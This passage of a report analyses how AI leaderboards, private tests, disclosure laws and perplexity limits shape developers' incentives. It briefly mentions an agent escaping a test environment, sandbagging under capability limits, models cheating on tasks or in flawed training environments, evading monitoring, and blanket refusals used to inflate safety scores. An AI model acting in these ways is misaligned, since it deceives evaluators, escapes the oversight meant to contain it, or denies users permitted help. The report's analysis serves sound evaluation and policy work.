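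|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 90% | 4 GB | **68.5** | 47.0 | 25.5 |
| Medium | 84% | 12 GB | 66.0 | **48.0** | 30.0 |
| Small | 81% | 14 GB | 64.3 | 47.5 | **30.8** |

The top place was fairly stable in practice, although different weights can produce different winners. Under the default weights, the most accurate model, DeBERTa, came first on all four of the original leaderboards. When Ma and colleagues divided the weight for one task among accuracy, speed and memory, DeBERTa stayed first, but a small, fast model replaced one that used a lot of memory in third place.

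The default weighting gives half the weight to performance and an eighth to each of the other measures, because equal weights would favour useless models that are small and fast. Even so, on sentiment analysis a program that always gave the same answer scored 57.9, ahead of FastText, a real classifier, with 57.4. The fairness and robustness tests checked whether a model's answer changed when the testers altered names or spelling. The program scored 100% on both because it ignored its input and so never changed its answer.

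### A table, an index or a minimum standard

A leaderboard with several measures can show them in separate columns, combine them into a weighted index, or require a minimum result on some of them and rank the models that pass. Suppose three models have the following results:

| Model | Accuracy | Honesty | Index with 80% weight on accuracy | Index with equal weights | At least 70% on honesty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
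| Bold | 80% | 60% | **76.0** | 70.0 | No |
| Balanced | 74% | 75% | 74.2 | 74.5 | **Yes** |
| Cautious | 65% | 90% | 70.0 | **77.5** | Yes |

Bold leads the first index and Cautious leads the second. Balanced wins if models must score at least 70% for honesty and those that pass are ranked by accuracy. The separate columns have no overall winner, since no model beats another on both measures.

An index rewards every improvement, but it also lets a developer offset a weakness with a strength. The weights determine how much lost honesty a gain in accuracy can offset. With 80% of the weight on accuracy and the rest on honesty, a model can lose 4 points of honesty for each point of accuracy it gains and keep the same score. Open rubrics have the same problem when they set a penalty for false answers, but they at least state the penalty in the question.

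A minimum standard prevents this kind of compensation below the threshold. Bold's developer can't win by adding accuracy until the model gains 10 points of honesty. Honesty above the threshold earns nothing, so Cautious's developer might trade its extra 20 points for accuracy. Luck also matters near the threshold. If a test has a margin of error of 5 points, a model whose true honesty is 68% will sometimes pass, and a developer with several variants can submit the one that did. Minimum standards are easier to set for costs than for honesty. Ma and colleagues mention EfficientQA, a question-answering contest, as an example of competitions that have reported or capped the cost of running a model.

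Separate columns give readers the most information and let them weigh the trade-offs. Their effect on developers depends on which column customers and journalists look at. If everyone sorts the table by accuracy, developers gain little from improving on the other measures. A leaderboard that reports an average can also include a figure for a model's weak spots. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) suggests reporting the result at the 10th percentile of tasks and weighting tasks by how often people use models for them.

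### Why varied tests make rankings unstable

Combining results into one order causes a further problem, which political theorists know from elections. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow began to show that no voting system can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat each task as a voter that ranks the models. Arrow's theorem then implies that no method of combining these rankings can always meet all of these conditions:

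- No single task decides the result regardless of the others.
- A model that does better than another on every task ranks above it.
- Adding a third model doesn't change the order of the first two.
- The method works for every possible set of rankings.

Mean win rates, which HELM uses, fail the third condition. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks:

| Number of tasks | Order of three models | Order after model D joins |
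|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

At first, models A and B each win 10 of their 18 comparisons and tie for first place. Then model D joins, losing to B on all nine tasks but beating A on three. B now leads with 19 wins to A's 16, although neither A nor B has changed.

The Dynascore has a similar weakness, because adding a model can change the exchange rates. In the earlier example with equal weights, the medium model won. Suppose someone enters a fourth model that is worse than the other three on both measures, with 80% accuracy and 2 GB of free memory. It differs from the small model by 12 GB and 1 point of accuracy, which raises the average exchange rate from 1 to 4.67 GB per point. Memory now counts for much less, and the large model takes first place with a score of 45.4 to the medium model's 43.3.

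Zhang and Hardt measured the problem in 18 benchmarks. In the seven that average task scores, they replaced some correct answers in the answer key with random ones. This leaves the expected order of the models on each task unchanged but reduces that task's influence on the average. In the eleven that use win rates, they added weaker models and checked whether the order of the leaders changed. The more the model rankings differed between tasks, the more the overall ranking could change. The correlation between the two was 0.96 for the benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that use win rates.

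These figures describe the worst changes that a search could find, so ordinary rankings are more stable. But they matter to anyone who wants to combine accuracy with honesty and safety, because those properties often rank models differently. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) found a related problem even among tests of language understanding, where the order of the models depended on the choice of tasks. *ONEBench to Test Them All* (2024) combines rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, a statistical method that the paper describes as robust to irrelevant additions. Separate columns and fixed minimum standards avoid the problem, since adding a model can't change another model's honesty result or whether it passes.

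### Properties that nobody has thought to test

A leaderboard can't measure a danger that its designers don't know about, however many measures it publishes. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, analyses this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator wants models to do well on every task that matters to society but knows only some of those tasks. The developer wants the highest score and may know about tasks that the evaluator has missed.

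If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tests, the developer's reward depends only on those tests. The developer then does better to release a model that scores slightly higher, even if another is much safer in some untested way. Truong and colleagues prove that, for any fixed published set that leaves something out, the developer's best choice is in some circumstances not the best one for society.

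The theorem is about what an evaluator can guarantee. An omitted property can still improve as a side effect of work on the published tests, or because customers demand it. Adding a known property to the tests gives developers a direct reason to work on it, but there will always be unknown properties that the tests omit.

Their proposed remedy is to keep the tests private and choose among them at random. Suppose a week of training can raise a model's coding score by 3 points or its honesty score by 4. The developer's expected gain depends on what it thinks the evaluator will test:

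| Developer's belief about the test | Expected gain from training on coding | From training on honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly coding | 3.0 points | 0 points |
| 80% coding, 20% honesty | 2.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 50% coding, 50% honesty | 1.5 points | 2.0 points |

Working on honesty becomes the better choice once the developer thinks there is more than a 43% chance of an honesty test. This is true even if the evaluator has no such test. A well-informed developer that overestimates the evaluator's knowledge may therefore work on properties that the evaluator has never considered.

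### How private tests lose their secrecy

This belief is hard to maintain on a leaderboard that people update every week. After each round the developer learns more about what the evaluator tests and can specialise accordingly. If the developer starts with an accurate view of what matters to society, and the evaluator never changes its mix of tests, then:

loss to society ≤ 4B × kt / (kt + N)

Here N is the number of possible tasks, k is the number revealed in each round, t is the number of rounds, and B is the largest possible difference between two models' results on a task. With 400 tasks and four revealed per round, the loss after ten rounds is at most 36% of B. By the 34th round the limit exceeds B. Society can't lose more than B, so the formula no longer guarantees anything.

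Revealing fewer tasks slows the leak but makes the scores noisier. If a model's results vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, its average over four tasks has a standard error of about 10 points, compared with 2 points over 100 tasks. A leaderboard with errors of 10 points could not tell most of today's leading models apart.

The evaluator can also keep finding its own blind spots, for example through users' reports of failures, and add tests for them. Truong and colleagues simulated this with skills estimated from 48 AI systems' answers to MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. At first, the simulated evaluator knew about only four of the eight skills. Without new tests, the loss kept growing over 200 rounds, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks. When the evaluator regularly added tests, the loss rose at first and then fell. The simulation supports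 the argument's logic, but real developers may not respond as the model assumes. Real evaluators may also add tests slowly. HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year.

Private tests also have drawbacks. Outsiders can't check the questions, and an evaluator that sells services to developers might favour its clients. Testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the company's servers, where the company could record them. In their paper on public and private benchmarks, Truong and colleagues recommend keeping the questions and answers secret while publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The College Board does roughly this with the SAT, an American university entrance exam.

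A leaderboard can also publish its measures but conceal their weights. The same paper describes an economic model in which an employer announces two possible sets of weights and chooses between them at random, which leads the worker to spread effort over several tasks. This can work better than any open scheme if the worker dislikes risk and knows more than the employer about which tasks are easier. Letting users choose the weights might have a similar effect, unless most of them keep the default.

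### Training every model before the test

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, address a different problem: developers can raise a score by training specifically for the test. They assume that each developer has a model of a certain underlying quality and can pay for extra training to climb the ranking. A developer just behind a rival gains by training a little more, which gives the rival a reason to respond. They prove that under current practice there is generally no stable outcome, meaning one where no developer could gain by changing only its own amount of extra training.

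One proposed solution, called tune-before-test, is for the evaluator to give every model the same additional training on the tested task before measuring it. Further training then brings only small gains, so it is no longer worth the money to a developer. Under certain conditions there is exactly one stable outcome, in which no developer trains specially for the test and the models rank by underlying quality. In one case study, after the evaluator trained each model for 3,000 steps, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking.

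Extra training by the evaluator makes the headline score a better guide to the ability it is supposed to measure, but it gives developers no new reason to improve calibration or honesty if the score doesn't include them. The evaluator has to be able to train the models, which is difficult when a company doesn't release the weights. Because the extra training changes a model, evaluators should test honesty on the version people will use.

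### Whether ranking a property improves it

There is little evidence that developers improve a property once a leaderboard ranks it. The main papers on HELM and the Dynascore describe the systems at launch, so they contain no later models to compare. HELM Lite stopped measuring calibration a year later, which ended what could have become a useful series of measurements.

Artificial Analysis has ranked models on hallucination since November 2025, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Google's and OpenAI's hallucination rates later fell sharply, but Anthropic's rose with Claude Opus 5. There is no comparable group of developers whose models went unranked, so the ranking's effect cannot be separated from the effects of customers' complaints or better training methods.

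OpenAI reduced sycophancy within months of withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, but it was responding to public embarrassment and used its own tests, not a ranking. The dairy index is a closer parallel, although it was not the only reason fertility recovered.

An experiment could provide stronger evidence. An evaluator could measure ten properties of every leading model in private, choose five at random to publish on a leaderboard, and continue to measure all ten for a year or two. If the published five improved more, the ranking would be the likely cause. A second, secret test of each property would show whether the models had improved or only learned to do well on the published questions.

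## Proposals to make multi-measure reporting mandatory

A leaderboard can publish several measures, but developers still decide which of their own results to release. A legal duty to report would limit that choice. The EU, California and New York have passed laws on what developers of powerful models must disclose. These laws deal mainly with serious risks, and none requires a developer to publish a hallucination rate or a calibration error.

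### What the existing laws require

| Rules | Who reports | What officials receive | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models sold or released in the EU | Technical documentation with test results, on request | A summary of the training data |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Developers of the most powerful models that have signed it | A risk report on each model | A summary, where this helps to assess or reduce the risks |
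| California's SB 53 | Mainly developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Safety incidents, and summaries of the risks from models in internal use | A risk management plan, and a summary of risk assessments for each new model |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Mainly the same large developers | Safety incidents | Much the same as in California |

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has such risk. Article 55 requires developers to test these models with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, but doesn't name them. Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's research centre, expect benchmarks to be fundamental to deciding which models are classed as having systemic risk.

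The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter focuses on four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Signatories must normally bring in independent evaluators. The code lists a tendency to hallucinate among the traits that can contribute to these dangers, but doesn't prescribe a test for it or an acceptable rate.

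SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For each new model, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A risk is catastrophic, roughly, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers choose their own tests and may withhold trade secrets. They must normally report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

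Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to resemble California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary national agreement that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). An audit can confirm that a company follows its own procedures without producing a figure that buyers can compare with a competitor's.

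### Rules that would go further

A stricter law could require every developer to run the same tests and publish all the results. The tests might measure accuracy, false answers per 100 questions, calibration error, cheating rate and resistance to jailbreaks, each reported with a margin of error. Buyers could then compare developers on properties for which most now publish no comparable results.

The law could also specify where the results appear. Fargento wants companies to include an alignment score in their main launch tables. He suggests averaging the existing tests of unwanted behaviour, marking the average with an asterisk and linking to the separate results. He accepts that sycophancy, scheming and dishonesty are different faults that probably don't belong in one score, but he sees no reason to leave the column empty until everyone agrees on a formula. An average could, however, hide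 frequent cheating if the model rarely lies.

Another option is to set a minimum standard, which could be based on FAR.AI's estimates of what it costs to break a model's safeguards. If the law required that a universal jailbreak cost at least $10,000, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed FAR.AI's test, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 would have failed. Developers could choose their own defences as long as these worked. But attacks get cheaper as people share methods, so a model that passed at launch might fail six months later, and regulators would have to keep testing it.

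Independent testing would make any of these rules more reliable. A developer that runs its own tests can choose favourable instructions, such as telling the model to guess. An outside tester could give every model the same instructions and use new questions. It would need access to the version customers receive, and preferably income that doesn't depend on the companies it tests.

Leaderboards could require some of this reporting without legislation. Arena already sets conditions for launch scores, and it could refuse a launch score to any developer that hasn't published an agreed set of safety results. However, a developer that Arena turned away could advertise one of many other scores instead.

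Academic conferences can also set reporting requirements. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist that includes questions about reproducibility and statistical error. But companies usually launch their leading models on their own websites, so conference rules would not cover most of them.

Large buyers have more leverage, because a developer that refuses their conditions loses a sale. They can also ask for the measures that matter to them. A hospital could require developers to report how often a model gives false answers to medical questions, and a bank could require them to report how often a model cheats on tasks like the bank's own.

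### The cost of disclosing first

Suppose Company A's model lies in 8% of cases in an honesty test and Company B's lies in 12%. If only A publishes its result, the news is that A's model lies, and buyers have no figure for B's. Requiring both to publish would remove A's reason to withhold its result, because buyers could see that A's model did better.

In theory, buyers could solve this problem themselves by treating silence as a bad sign. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 how this can lead nearly every company to disclose. Suppose three companies' models lie in 5%, 10% and 15% of cases, and buyers know these figures but not which belongs to which company. If nobody publishes, buyers assume 10% for each. The company with 5% gains by publishing, after which buyers assume 12.5% for the other two. The company with 10% then gains by publishing, and buyers can work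 out that the last company has 15%.

The argument holds only if disclosure is free and buyers trust the results and notice what is missing. These conditions don't hold well for AI. Someone reading a launch announcement may not know that an honesty test exists, or whether the company ran it. Fargento asks how to make withholding a result more damaging than publishing a bad one, and a legal duty to publish would be one answer.

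A similar argument applies to caution in general. OpenAI says AI companies need shared rules so that the careful ones don't fall behind (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). After an agent escaped from a test environment, OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time in September, which it says had "a real competitive cost". It has not put a figure on that cost.

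Companies sometimes publish measurements voluntarily after a competitor does. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported measurements of how well successive OpenAI models predict text. He acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs. Anthropic did so on 4 December.

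This example is encouraging but unusually easy, because good results on text prediction make a company look technically strong, while results on an honesty test may be embarrassing. Companies with the worst results are the most likely to need a mandate, because they lose the most from comparison.

### Hospitals and restaurants that had to publish results

Compulsory reporting has a longer history in medicine. In 1990 New York State began publishing hospitals' death rates from heart bypass surgery. Some hospitals treat sicker patients than others, so the state adjusted the rates:

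risk-adjusted death rate = (actual deaths / expected deaths) × state average

Suppose 4 of a hospital's 100 patients die, although their ages and illnesses would lead doctors to expect 5 deaths. If the state's average death rate is 3%, the hospital's adjusted rate is 4/5 × 3%, or 2.4%.

Hannan, Kilburn and colleagues (1994), in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State*, reported that the risk-adjusted death rate fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992, from 4.17% to 2.45%. The unadjusted rate fell by only 21%, from 3.52% to 2.78%.

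The adjusted rate fell further because hospitals were recording more illness, which raised the number of expected deaths. Green and Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, found that the share of patients recorded as having chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% to 17.4% in two years. Some of this increase may have been real, but hospitals also had a reason to record every possible risk factor. In the example above, raising the expected deaths from 5 to 6 would cut the adjusted rate from 2.4% to 2.0% even if the same number of patients died.

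Researchers disagree about how much the reports helped patients. *The Effects of New York's Bypass Surgery Provider Profiling* (Peterson, DeLong and colleagues, 1998) found that deaths among elderly bypass patients fell by 33% in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. Its measure did not depend on the risk factors that hospitals recorded. But *Statewide Quality Improvement Initiatives and Mortality After Cardiac Surgery* (Ghali, Ash and colleagues, 1997) found that Massachusetts, which didn't publish such reports, also had a large fall in deaths.

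Another way to improve a published death rate is to avoid the sickest patients. Pennsylvania also issued reports on bypass surgery, and Schneider and Epstein (1996) surveyed doctors there for *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care*. Of the surgeons who replied, 63% said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared elderly heart patients in the two states with those elsewhere. They concluded that doctors and hospitals had selected healthier patients for surgery. Patients were also better matched to hospitals, but overall the reports raised costs and worsened outcomes, especially for the sickest. This is strong evidence that a published measure can do harm even when it adjusts for difficulty, though the study covered only the first years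 of reporting.

An AI developer could respond to a compulsory safety score by making its model refuse anything that resembles a dangerous request. A chemistry student with a harmless question would then get no help, yet the score would improve if it counted only harmful answers. Regulators would therefore also need to count refusals of legitimate requests.

The evidence from restaurants is weaker than it once seemed. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

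In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the fall in illness with better data and methods, and found no good evidence that the grades had caused it. A large salmonella outbreak had struck the area before the grades appeared, so illness would have fallen anyway. The restaurants' improved inspection scores therefore don't show that customers became safer. A mandate for AI would need a similar check against results in real use, such as the number of false statements in a sample of customers' conversations.

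### Weak tests, selective emphasis and cost

A bad test does more damage once the law requires it. If the law set a minimum of 0.65 on the safety test R-Judge, a program that labels everything "unsafe" would pass. Eriksson and colleagues report that outsiders often can't find out how, when or by whom a benchmark's data were created. They also cite research showing that more than 70% of the benchmark datasets used in prominent computer vision papers came from other domains. They argue that benchmarks need as much scrutiny as the models they measure.

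A legislature is poorly placed to choose tests, because models may score near the maximum on a test before the law takes effect. It could instead name the property to be reported, such as how often a model answers factual questions falsely, and let a regulator choose and replace the tests. The regulator could keep some questions secret, which would limit gaming but not prevent it. It could also run the old and new versions of a test side by side for a year, so that a change of test didn't look like a change in the models.

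Requiring many measures makes it easier for a company to find something to celebrate. Suppose each of 20 unrelated measures has a 5% chance of showing a notable improvement by luck. If nothing about the model has changed, the chance of at least one such result is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

A company required to report 20 figures could put them all in an appendix and build its announcement around one, such as its coding score. A rule could reduce this by naming a few main measures in advance and requiring companies to give them equal prominence. Journalists could still report only the coding score.

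Testing costs matter most to small developers. A testing programme that costs $100,000 a year takes 0.02% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million but 10% of that of a company earning $1 million. The American laws therefore put most of their duties on large developers. This protects competition but leaves the customers of small developers without test results. A public body could fill part of the gap by testing any widely used model at its own expense.

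### Perplexity as a capability limit

The measurements Pachocki published in November are part of a more ambitious proposal to use a single number to help set limits on AI companies. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training, and lower is better. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely next tokens.

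Researchers often give the logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4.

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. On 30 November, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman backed the idea in the company's statement *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin notes that the statement doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to enforce it or propose a penalty for breaking it.

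Developers competing on a leaderboard want the best score they can get, but under a perplexity limit, a developer that wants to keep training would benefit from a score that understates its model's ability. Eriksson and colleagues mention a related problem called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Outside testers, who usually worry about exaggerated results, would have to look for hidden ability under a limit.

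Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal but described three drawbacks of relying on pretraining loss, the first being that it doesn't reflect what a model later learns through reinforcement learning. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply by 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 for overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

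OpenAI's models illustrate the same weakness. Mowshowitz observes that perplexity hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which appeared almost three years later. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* uses reasoning models with downloadable weights to estimate how much a perplexity limit might slow progress. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did among the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most halve the pace of progress.

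Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can make the loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable.

Subtler changes could work too. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for the loss of 13 models on held-out material from the company's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year. Suppose a developer altered a model so that, for one token in every 1,000, it assigned a probability of one in a billion to a token it would otherwise have predicted almost perfectly. The loss, measured in natural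 logarithms, would rise by about 0.021, nearly cancelling a year of progress at the earlier rate.

The third drawback, and the most relevant to unscored properties, is that an agreement to limit only pretraining would give companies more reason to invest in reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce behaviour that people didn't intend. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit meant to improve safety could therefore lead companies to do more of the training in which models learn to cheat.

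Kaplan would also track overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026) similarly argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that progress in monitoring and AI's share of development work deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures. Pachocki had never proposed using perplexity alone and had acknowledged that it misses advances outside pretraining. The two companies therefore disagree more about how much weight to give perplexity than about whether to use several measures.

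Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit despite its faults. They expect that others would notice blatant gaming and that companies could amend the standard over time. They also think an outside body could fairly easily create a shared test set. This would help with another problem Mowshowitz raises, that companies' current figures are hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. To catch subtle manipulation, auditors would also have to read each company's training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to check for hidden abilities.
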